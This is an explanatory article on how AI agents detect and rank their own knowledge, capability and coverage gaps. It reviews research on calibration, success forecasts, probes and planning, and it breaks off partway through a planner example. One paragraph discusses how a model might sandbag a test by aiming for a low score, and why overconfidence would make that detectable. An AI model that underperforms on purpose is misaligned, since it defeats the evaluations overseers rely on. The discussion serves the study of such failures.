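# How AI systems identify and prioritise their own knowledge and coverage gaps

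## Kinds of gap, and the steps from noticing one to acting on it

An AI system acting on someone's behalf usually lacks some of the facts its task requires, does some kinds of work badly, and has examined only part of what it is responsible for. Gap identification means finding these missing facts, weak skills and unexamined parts. Prioritisation means choosing which of them deserve effort, since no system can address them all. Psychologists studied both in human learners long before such systems existed, under the name of metacognition (roughly, thinking about one's own thinking), and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

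The systems discussed here are mostly language-model agents. An agent is a language model, which takes in text and produces text, run in a loop by a surrounding program called the harness. The harness sends the model a task and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a database query. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Many agents also have a long-term memory, which the position paper *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes as a store of facts and of the agent's own past experience. An agent's knowledge can therefore be in the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the current record or the memory, and the agent may be able to use its tools to find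 some of what it doesn't know.

For overseers, the people or bodies entitled to set, limit or stop what an agent does, an agent that misses its gaps is a risk because it fails confidently. *LProp* (2026), a paper on how uncertainty spreads through an agent's work, points out that unchecked assumptions can then cost money or damage data, where a chatbot would only have given a wrong answer. An agent that tries to fill its gaps without limit is also a risk, because it may take on work nobody assigned and often has the means to do so. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that could install software, run any command and rewrite their own configuration without understanding these actions well enough to take them safely.

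### Knowledge, capability and coverage

Suppose a company puts a language-model agent in charge of its payment service, the software that charges customers' cards through an outside card processor and enters every payment in a ledger. The agent can read and change the code, run tests and query past records. It faces four difficulties.

1. The retry question. The service must try a charge again when the connection to the processor times out. The agent does not know whether the processor discards the repeated request or bills the customer twice.
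2. The ledger move. The agent has to shift the ledger to a new database layout while payments continue. On a practice copy it manages this without losing an entry about six times in ten.
3. The unread records. Last year's payments left 200,000 records. The agent has read 1,000 of them and has tested the service against the cases they contain.
4. The yen error. The agent has rewritten the code that sends prices to the processor, and the new code multiplies every price by 100, because the processor counts in cents. But the yen has no cents, and the processor takes yen amounts as they stand. A customer who owes 5,000 yen will pay 500,000. About 200 of last year's records are in yen and would show the correct form; none of them is among the 1,000 that the agent read.

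The retry question is a knowledge gap, which means the agent lacks a fact or rule relevant to its task, or has it wrong. The ledger move exposes a capability gap, a kind of task the agent cannot do reliably with its current skills and tools. The unread records are a coverage gap, a part of a domain the agent has not examined, tested or recorded. The yen error is also a knowledge gap, because the agent has a rule wrong. It is more dangerous than the retry question only because the agent does not notice it.

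Different kinds of gap need different remedies. One look at the processor's documentation may settle the retry question. No document will make the agent good at moving ledgers, so it needs practice or a better tool, or it can leave the job to an engineer. Unread records have to be read, though reading them may turn up nothing. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes agents that look for the source of their own confusion before they respond to it, and distinguishes missing knowledge, limited capability and an ambiguous request. (An ambiguous request is also a knowledge gap on the definition above, since what the person wants is a fact that bears on the task.) The boundaries can blur, because what looks like a lack of skill may be a missing fact, such as a single undocumented database setting that makes the ledger moves fail.

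Some uncertainty comes from chance rather than from a gap. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) separates questions that become answerable once someone supplies a missing fact from questions about chance, which no tool call can resolve. For example, which of tomorrow's payments will time out is a question about chance. An agent that mistakes it for a knowledge gap can keep searching until its budget runs out.

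Whether something is a gap depends on what the agent is responsible for and how well it must perform. The retry rule does not matter to an agent that only edits the wording of the checkout page. Six successes in ten are enough for a practice copy that anyone can restore, but not for the live ledger. The unread records are a gap if the agent must cover last year's payments, but not if it is responsible only for payments made since it took over. In *Metamemory*, a study of how people judge and manage their own memory, Nelson and Narens (1990) call a learner's standard the norm of study. It is the degree of mastery the learner thinks necessary now in order to pass the test later. Learners stop studying an item when they judge that they have reached that norm.

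This stopping rule has a consequence that a little algebra brings out. Let *s* be the learner's actual mastery and *r* the mastery that the task requires, so that the real gap is *r* − *s*. The learner works with a chosen standard *n* and a judged level of mastery *j*, and perceives a gap of *n* − *j*. Subtracting the perceived gap from the real one leaves

(*r* − *n*) + (*j* − *s*),

which is the amount by which the standard falls short of the requirement, plus the amount by which the learner overrates itself. Either can hide a gap completely. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens report, students had instructions to study each item until they were sure of recalling it perfectly. They then recalled 49%. If they really were as sure as the instructions demanded, they perceived a gap of zero and had one of 51 points, all of it from overrating. Some may simply have tired of studying, and Nelson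 and Narens leave the role of motivation open; the students also had only one session with each item. The payment agent could go wrong on the other term. If it counts a ledger move as a success whenever no entry disappears, while the company also needs every balance to stay readable throughout, its standard is too low and an accurate count of its successes will not help.

### Known unknowns and blind spots

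A known unknown is a gap that the agent can state as a question. The retry question is one. The state of the unread records is another, because the agent does not know what they contain but knows that it has not read them. A blind spot, or unknown unknown, is a gap that the agent does not notice, so it acts with unwarranted confidence. Any of the three kinds of gap can be a blind spot. For example, an agent that had never rehearsed a ledger move but assumed the move would succeed would have a blind spot about its own capability.

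Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, sort the errors of classifiers, programs that assign cases to classes, by confidence. An error made with low confidence is a known unknown, and one made with high confidence is an unknown unknown. In the paper's example, a classifier has learned from pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates these perfectly, so the classifier may rely on colour alone and then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. The yen error has the same origin. Every record the agent read was in a currency with cents, and the wrong rule fitted all of them.

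It follows that nobody can find blind spots by reviewing the least confident outputs first, since the white dog comes near the end of that queue. Lakkaraju and colleagues turned to an outside source of true answers, an oracle in their terms, which in practice is often a person. Their method sorts the confident predictions into groups of similar cases, asks the oracle about a few from each group, and then spends more of a fixed budget of questions on the groups where errors turn up. It works only if the errors cluster and the available features can describe the clusters. In the dog example they can, because the pictures show noses and whiskers that the classifier ignored. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, took up a worse case, in which an agent that learned in simulation has no feature at all for some difference that matters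 in the real world. To that agent two different situations are one and the same, and it cannot predict its own mistakes. (Worse still is unawareness, where an agent lacks the concept it would need even to state the possibility; the payment agent has the concept of a currency without cents and has merely failed to apply it.)

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates, gives only limited protection against unnoticed gaps. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) argues that agents can have calibrated confidence while working from an incomplete picture of the task, and that they then keep acting because nothing triggers doubt. In the payment example, one payment in a thousand is in yen. If the agent bills all the others correctly and gives every charge a 99.9% chance of being right, it is perfectly calibrated but still overcharges every customer in Japan a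 hundredfold.

### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens divide thinking into two levels. The object level does the work, such as learning a list of words, and the meta level holds a model of the object level. In their terms, monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level about how the work is going. Control is the flow of information down to the object level, which starts, continues or stops an activity. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking tells the speaker nothing about the other end of the line, so control needs monitoring as well.

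They also treat people's reports about their own minds as imperfect measurements, and researchers have to find out where those reports track performance and where they distort it. The same approach suits a language model that gives its confidence as 90%. That figure is an output like any other, and only comparing it with results can show how reliable it is.

In a software agent, the meta level need not be the model. The company's engineers might fix the list of tests, choose the success measure and decide what the agent practises, leaving it only the object-level work. Liu and van der Schaar call this arrangement extrinsic, and call it intrinsic when the agent makes these decisions itself. They want the work divided between the two, with oversight that develops along with the agent's abilities. Definitions of monitoring vary in this literature, and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) includes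 the regulation of behaviour in its own. The older separation of monitoring from regulation is more useful, because an agent can judge its own state well and still do nothing about it.

### From detection to checking

Between them, monitoring and control take an agent through five steps.

1. Detect. The agent compares what the task requires with what it has, and lists the suspected gaps, as questions where it can.
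2. Assess. For each gap it estimates the kind, the chance and size of the harm if the gap stays open, and the cost of closing it.
3. Rank. It decides which gaps to close, in what order and with how much effort. Decision theorists have a measure for this, the value of information.
4. Act. It looks something up, runs a test, practises, asks a person or hands the job over. It may also go ahead with the gap open and put that on record.
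5. Check. It compares the result with the standard and corrects its earlier estimates, which then feed the next round of detection.

The retry question goes through these steps easily. During detection, the agent notices the question. During assessment, it finds that a wrong guess would double-bill every customer whose payment times out, and that one search would give the answer, so it puts the question at the top of the list. The agent reads the documentation, then sends the same request twice to the processor's test system and checks that only one charge appears.

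An error in one step can carry over into later ones, most plainly when the agent never raises a question and so has nothing to assess or rank. An error in assessment is less visible, because the agent still produces a list and works through it. Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003) studied the effects of such errors in people in *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts*. They had 66 students read six texts, rate their understanding of each, take a test, choose which texts to reread, and take a second test. One group wrote keywords for each text some time after reading it and before rating it, which made their ratings much more accurate than those of a group that wrote keywords immediately or a group that wrote none. All three groups did about equally well on the first test, and the number of texts they reread did not differ reliably. On the texts they chose to reread,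 the delayed-keyword group had scored only 27% on the first test, against 43% and 44% in the other groups, and they raised this to 71%, against 51% and 57%. They gained more from the same effort because they chose texts they had understood poorly. The groups with less accurate ratings also followed those ratings less closely when choosing, so part of their loss may have come from the ranking step.

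*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) set a comparable task for 20 language models from the Qwen, GPT-OSS, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM, GPT-5 and Kimi families. Each model received pools of about 30 problems and half the tokens (units of text) it had used when it attempted them all. It had to say in advance which problems it would try, in what order, and how many tokens each would get. The task therefore combines assessment (judging feasibility and the tokens needed) with ranking (selecting and ordering problems). On a scale where 0 is the result of a random order and 1 is that of a planner who knows every outcome and token count beforehand, the plans averaged 0.10 when the token amounts were advisory and −0.60 when they were binding. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta then kept each plan's selection and order but replaced its token amounts with the measured number plus a fifth, which recovered 89%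 of the difference. The ranking was thus slightly better than chance, and misjudged token amounts caused most of the drop. The scoring may be too strict, since it compares each amount with a single recorded attempt, and a model told to be brief might have finished with fewer tokens.

An agent can also assess a gap correctly but fail to pass that assessment on to the next step. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, trace this to the form in which steps hand over their results. A tool call contains only a tool's name and arguments, so a near-tie between two options can produce exactly the same call as a firm decision, and the component that receives it can't tell which it was. They call it confidence laundering when a shaky decision looks sound because it is well formed. Attaching a confidence score helps only in part, as *LProp* observes, because the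 score leaves out the alternatives that a later step would need to revise the decision. For example, a later step can do little with the payment agent's record if it reads "retry added, confidence 0.7", but can investigate further if the record says that the agent has not confirmed how the processor treats duplicates.

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, looked for such losses in working agents. They gave agents tasks in which the evidence contradicted what the model already believed, and scored separately whether the agent identified the conflict, followed up with a new tool call, and warned the user when its final answer was wrong. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90% for identification on a set of hard web-search questions, using a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, but it often gave wrong answers without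 a warning. Across all the agents, which also included OpenHands with GPT-5, Qwen-Agent with two Qwen3.5 models and Nvidia's Nemotron orchestrator, mentions of the conflicting answer peaked in the first tenth of the run, then declined. Adding an instruction to name unresolved conflicts raised GPT-5's rate of warnings on one benchmark from 1.6% to 60.7% of its wrong answers, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. GPT-5 could evidently express the doubt when asked, but it is unclear whether the model or the harness is responsible for omitting it otherwise, because the study did not try each model in each harness.

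Checking should catch what the other steps missed, but it can do so only if it draws on something they did not. The entry *Metacognition* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that when people reason in a hurry, an answer that comes easily seems correct to them. A software agent's own tests can give it the same false confidence. The payment agent, which wrote code that multiplies yen prices by 100, may well write a test that expects 5,000 yen to be sent as 500,000. That test would pass however often the agent ran it, but a single record of a yen payment from last year would show the mistake.

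## Predicting one's own success and failure

To assess a capability gap, an agent needs to estimate its chance of success. The payment agent can base its estimate for the ledger move on a rehearsal, in which it succeeded about six times in ten, but most tasks come without one. If the company asks for a filter that catches stolen cards, the agent has to judge from the request, and perhaps from the code, whether it can build it. An estimate of one's own knowledge or chance of success is called a self-assessment.

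Early work on language models dealt with factual questions. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) measured whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly, and called the predicted probability P(IK), for "probability that I know". *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to P(IS), "probability that I succeed". An agent's success can depend on a long series of file edits, commands and tests as well as on knowing the relevant facts.

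### Where an estimate can come from

The simplest method is for the harness to send the model a description of the task and request its estimated chance of success as a percentage. This works with any model, including those whose providers show customers only text.

Another method is to measure how often repeated samples agree. A model usually picks each token at random from probabilities it has computed, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. An answer that appears in 18 of 20 runs has more support than one that appears in 8. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used these frequencies to measure confidence in three Claude models that do not return token probabilities. When a model does return them, one run is enough. But agreement only measures consistency, so it would not reveal the payment agent's error of multiplying yen prices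 by 100, which the agent would make every time. On a long task, the agent would also have to do the whole job several times to produce the estimate, which would then come too late to be a forecast.

A probe reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers record the activations for many questions, note which questions the model then answered correctly, and fit a simple formula that predicts from the activations whether an answer will be correct. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Probes need access to these internal numbers, so outsiders can use them only on models whose weights are public.

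A separate competence model needs no such access. It is another program, which learns from records of past attempts what kinds of task the agent tends to complete. The company could build one from its log of the payment agent's work, using features as crude as the length of the request. Such a program is only as good as its records, and a task unlike any in the log gives it little to go on. (None of these methods helps much with a failure that the agent has no way to represent.)

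### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

A calibrated agent completes 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Overconfidence is the mean predicted probability of success minus the actual success rate. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks the agent will solve than to tasks it will fail. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen task the agent solved had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen task it failed, with a tie counting as half. AUROC is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing.

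Suppose three agents forecast the same five tasks, and each then solves the first two and fails the rest.

| Task | Outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a receipt | solved | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Extend the price list | solved | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Write the refund code | failed | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Move the ledger | failed | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Build the stolen-card filter | failed | 50% | 40% | 60% |
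| Mean forecast | 40% solved | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Overconfidence | | 30 points | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.54 |

Pairing each of the two solved tasks with each of the three failed ones gives six pairs. Agent A orders five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, but it is badly overconfident. Its one ordering error is rating the refund code above the price list. Agent B is perfectly calibrated on these tasks but doesn't distinguish between them. Zero overconfidence does not guarantee calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average, as Agent C's do. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting the forecasts into bands, taking the difference between forecast and success rate within each band, and averaging the sizes of those differences. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each forecast and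 the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and Agent B scores better on it here than Agent A.

Overconfidence is easier to correct than poor discrimination. Subtracting 30 points from every forecast of Agent A removes its overconfidence without changing the order of the forecasts, and hence the AUROC. Suppose each task pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure. The expected profit at a success probability *p* is then *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so a task is worth taking when *p* is above one half. On its original forecasts, Agent A takes four tasks, solves two and earns nothing. On the corrected forecasts, it takes only the receipt task and earns $1. But no correction that preserves the order of the forecasts can improve discrimination, which requires the agent to have better information about the tasks or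 about itself.

### Forecasts with money at stake

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured both qualities on coding tasks. They first tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model estimated its chance of solving each problem as a percentage, and attempted the problem separately. When asking for the estimate, the researchers warned the model that failing a problem it had claimed it could solve would be a very serious mistake. The models ran without hidden reasoning, since a model that reasons first could solve the whole problem before giving its estimate.

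Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Llama and GPT models with greater general capability showed no clear improvement. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve too, but most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

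Barkan and colleagues then offered models nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for solving a BigCodeBench problem and charging $1 for failure. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result, and all of this stayed in its record for the next contract. The problems came from a set of 271 that every model had solved and a set of 193 that every model had failed. The experiment ran all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of the two kinds of problem. (GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, had a slightly modified set.) Accepting or declining every contract would therefore have earned nothing on average, while perfect foresight would have earned 50 cents a contract.

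Experience of failure changed some models much more than others. GPT 4.1 kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose, but its AUROC did not. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned substantially more with experience, but they became only slightly better at distinguishing problems they could solve from those they couldn't. The extra profit therefore came mostly from accepting fewer contracts, as with Agent A after its correction. Every model still predicted a success rate above 50% after a history in which half of the problems were too hard for it.

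The decisions themselves were close to rational given the forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit *w*, Barkan and colleagues looked for the threshold *t* that best separated the forecasts on accepted contracts from those on declined ones, and found that the models kept to such thresholds quite consistently. They then worked back to how much each model valued money. At the threshold a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility *u* satisfies

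*t* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *t*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

If *u*(0) = 0, *u*(1) = 1 and the threshold at zero profit is 0.75, then *u*(−1) must be −3, so losing a dollar weighs three times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. This risk aversion explains why a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's forecasts caused a large drop in the contracts it accepted.

This evidence of rationality is weaker than it looks. The equation makes *u*(*w*) a weighted average of its two neighbours, so the recovered utility always rises with profit if the thresholds are strictly between 0 and 1, though Barkan and colleagues count this rise in the models' favour. The consistent thresholds are stronger evidence, but a model that accepts nearly everything passes that test trivially. The models also had to give the percentage immediately before the decision, so they could match one to the other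 as they wrote. The result does support the narrower conclusion that the losses came from inflated forecasts and not from a failure to act on them.

In the last experiment, the models worked as agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repair tasks, with up to 70 tool calls per task and a new forecast after each call. Barkan and colleagues expected the forecasts to improve as the agents got to know the code, but only GPT 4o became substantially less overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination rose at first, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, then fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail. Four of the ten configurations discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than at the first step. The configurations with hidden reasoning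 switched on (o1, GPT 5.1, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5) forecast no better than the others and sometimes worse.

Barkan and colleagues see one advantage for overseers in models' overconfidence. To hide its ability by aiming for a particular low score on a test, a model would have to know which questions it could answer. An overconfident model would score below its target, probably by enough for testers to notice. Models that were better at assessing themselves would be harder to catch this way.

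### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues tested models on harder repairs, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro with changes averaging 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. In one condition, the second agent saw only the task and the code. In another, it saw the finished repair. In a third, it saw the finished repair and was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

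| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean forecast, before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean forecast, after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean forecast, after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC, before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

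Gemini 3 Pro had the widest gap between predicted and actual success after the work, at 77% against 22%. Its forecasts before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another. For all three models, agents that had read the finished repair were slightly worse at telling successes from failures than agents that had not. With 100 tasks, and only 22 successes in Gemini's case, none of these differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent forecast a 45% chance of success beforehand, noting that the repair depended on the exact name of a browser setting. The agent that saw the finished repair gave it 82%, but the repair failed.

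Asking for bugs lowered every model's forecasts, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its forecasts by almost the same amount for good repairs as for bad ones. This is the same correction applied to Agent A. A statistical adjustment of the ordinary forecasts worked far better, reducing the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when asking for bugs. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, forecasts fell more for bad repairs, as expected if the search finds real faults, though the sample is again too small to be conclusive. The search also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

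A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped much. Before starting work, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right, because the models mostly predicted success.

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, estimates taken partway through the work fell, whereas those of Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models rose. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. It fell about as far on successes as on failures, so the drop did little to distinguish them. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work for its forecast, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent reading the record and told it to consider signs of confusion. Either difference could explain why confidence fell instead of rising,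 so overseers should not draw strong conclusions from the direction of the change.

### Whether larger models assess themselves better

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared models on tasks in a computer terminal, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. They tested one large model, GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, and two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B further trained on terminal work. Before starting a task, each model saw only the description and gave five forecasts of its success, which Suvarna and colleagues averaged. Each model attempted every task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its real chance of success than the single attempt in most studies.

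On a benchmark of 100 tasks, overconfidence (mean forecast minus actual success rate) was 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark of 89 tasks, it was 15, 24 and 41. Adding the overconfidence to the actual success rates on the easier benchmark (72.8%, 55.1% and 42.0%) gives mean forecasts of about 86%, 77% and 80%. These forecasts are broadly similar, so the larger model's lower overconfidence mostly reflects its higher success rate. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

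The Brier scores on the easier benchmark, 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and between 0.30 and 0.40 for the small models, also need careful interpretation. A forecaster that gave every task GLM-5.2's average success rate would score 0.728 × 0.272, or about 0.20. GLM-5.2 did slightly worse than this forecaster, which would need to know the average in advance. Suvarna and colleagues report no AUROC, and it remains unclear how well any of the three models could predict which tasks it would fail.

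The evidence that GLM-5.2 is better at judging finished work is stronger. Each model scored the same 32 attempts per task, all by Qwen3.5-9B, and the harness kept the attempt with the highest score. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2's choices were correct 64.6% of the time, compared with 55.4% for Tmax-9B and 54.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. Choosing at random would have been correct 42.0% of the time, and choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have reached 85.0%. Since all three models judged the same attempts, GLM-5.2's higher success rate at doing the tasks itself cannot explain its lead. However, GLM-5.2 is the only large model of the three, and it differs from the other two in many ways besides size.

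### Confidence inferred from choices

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, it may be imitating the many expressions of confidence in its training text rather than drawing on any internal state. Ackerman therefore avoided asking for a percentage. In his Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of questions alone, which shows what it knows. It then sees a record of a teammate's performance and goes through the questions again, choosing whether to answer each one or pass it to the teammate. The aim is to maximise the team's score, so the model does better if it delegates the questions it would get wrong.

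Ackerman measured how closely these choices followed the model's earlier successes, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as subject and question length. Across four sets of questions and 17 models released from early 2024 to August 2025, the correlation was often significant but never exceeded 0.3. Success is a noisy measure of confidence, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. When Ackerman instead used the spread of the model's token probabilities, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which suggests that some internal signal influences the choice. Models running in thinking mode seemed to do worse. Newer models generally did better, in contrast to the mixed trends that Barkan and colleagues found.

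The models also relied on misleading visible cues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever raised the team's score above the better partner's solo score, by 5.4 points on one set and 8.6 on another.

A model can fail in this game because it sets its threshold for delegating badly, or because it can't reliably tell which questions it would get right. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same experiments, separates the two causes. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too often. A model could do either and still have some self-knowledge. Grok 3, for instance, showed significant self-knowledge on all four sets of questions.

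Abstention tests let a model decline to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that four models working without reasoning abstained on 6% to 83% of questions, depending on the model and the test. They always abstained more often on wrong answers than on correct ones, but the difference was only 3 to 22 percentage points. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model knows where its gaps are.

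### What a stated confidence measures

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether internal confidence causes abstention. They took 25 questions on which Gemma 3 27B was confident and 25 on which it was not, all answered correctly, and subtracted the average activations for the unconfident group from those for the confident group. Adding the difference to the model's activations on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. This shows that the difference affects whether the model abstains, but it is less certain that the difference represents confidence in the answer. The researchers had sorted the questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining, so the difference may partly encode abstention itself. Their statistical analysis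 attributes most of the effect to shifts in confidence, but those shifts also reflect the probability of the abstention option.

Kumaran tested what a model's stated confidence tracks. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no hint of what would follow. Later it saw its answer again and either committed to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or abstained. If stated confidence measured correctness, it should predict commitment only about as well as it predicts correctness. For the models without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B), confidence stated on a scale of ten verbal labels predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in every comparison, by 0.05 to 0.26 of AUROC. Confidence taken from token probabilities did not predict commitment better than correctness overall, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better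 than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80.

The same pattern could arise if stated confidence were an honest but noisy estimate of correctness and the model simply committed whenever it was high enough. To test this, Kumaran removed from the stated confidence everything it shared with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted commitment but barely predicted correctness. The same split between commitment and correctness appeared in four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on. This evidence suggests that stated confidence reflects an internal state closer to a readiness to stand by an answer than to an estimate of its truth. That would explain why decisions in the contract experiment agreed with forecasts that were wrong.

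Models also seem to have better information about their chances of success than they state. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to activations recorded after a model had read a question but before it began to answer. In three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes predicted correct answers to factual questions better than the models' own stated forecasts did. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for a probe that predicts whether code will pass its tests, against 0.66 for a prediction based only on the length of the request. Success is harder to predict this way when a model reasons at length. With GPT-OSS-20B set to do so, the linear probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reached only 0.64 on one measure, though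 a more flexible probe reached 0.76. These results show that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the agent can use it.

### Training on outcomes

One way to get such information into an agent's own forecasts is to reward it for accurate ones. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, state at every step its confidence *c* that the whole task would succeed. The core of the reward was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward works out as

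1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)².

The agent controls only the last term, and makes it vanish by stating *c* = *p*, so honesty is the best policy.

Training on recorded runs raised the agent's AUROC from near chance to 0.68 on household tasks in a text simulation, 0.72 on text adventures and 0.85 on a simulated shopping site. Part of that gain may be trivial. When steps from many runs are pooled, confidence can rank them correctly because a task is easy, because an attempt is going well, or because the stage of the run itself predicts the outcome. A competence model given only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained agent on household tasks and text adventures. After removing what those two inputs could explain, Hathidara found 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81 for the trained agent and roughly chance for the untrained one, so some of the improvement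 is real.

Training a live agent on its own attempts at the household tasks cut its ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate. Early discrimination improved more modestly, with AUROC rising by 0.05 to 0.10, and each version had only one training run. Comparing attempts at the same task showed that the gain came from recognising at the first step which tasks the agent was likely to fail. The agent had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Similar training might teach the payment agent that it completes six in ten ledger moves, but halfway through a move it could still have little idea whether that move would fail.

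## Noticing missing information while planning and acting

A forecast for a whole task does not identify the missing fact that may make it fail. The payment agent could give its retry code a 50% chance of working without identifying that the outcome depends on how the processor handles repeated requests. Such gaps usually appear during the work, when a step needs information the agent lacks. Planning programs had explicit methods for detecting this long before language models existed, and these methods are a good standard of comparison because anyone can inspect how they work.

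### Preconditions the agent must know to hold

A classical planner has a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The planner looks for a sequence in which each action's preconditions hold when the agent reaches it and the goal holds at the end. The simplest planners assume complete information, so every condition is either true or false. Petrick and Bacchus dropped that assumption in *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*. Their planner uses a logic of knowledge to represent what the agent knows, and treats each action as an update to that knowledge.

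K*p* means "the agent knows that *p*". For any condition *p*, either K*p* holds, K(not *p*) holds, or neither does. The third case is a known unknown. A sensing action, such as looking something up, turns it into one of the other two. Bacchus points out in *Representations to Support Planning, Sensing, and Execution under Incomplete Knowledge* that an agent working inside a computer can often treat the results of sensing as accurate. His example is "ls", the command that lists the files in a directory.

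Suppose a planner of this kind ran the payment service and a customer's charge had just timed out.

1. The goal is that the customer pays exactly once. Resending the charge would achieve it, on the precondition that the processor discards repeated requests.
2. The planner looks for this condition in its store of knowledge and finds neither the condition nor its negation, so it cannot yet use the action.
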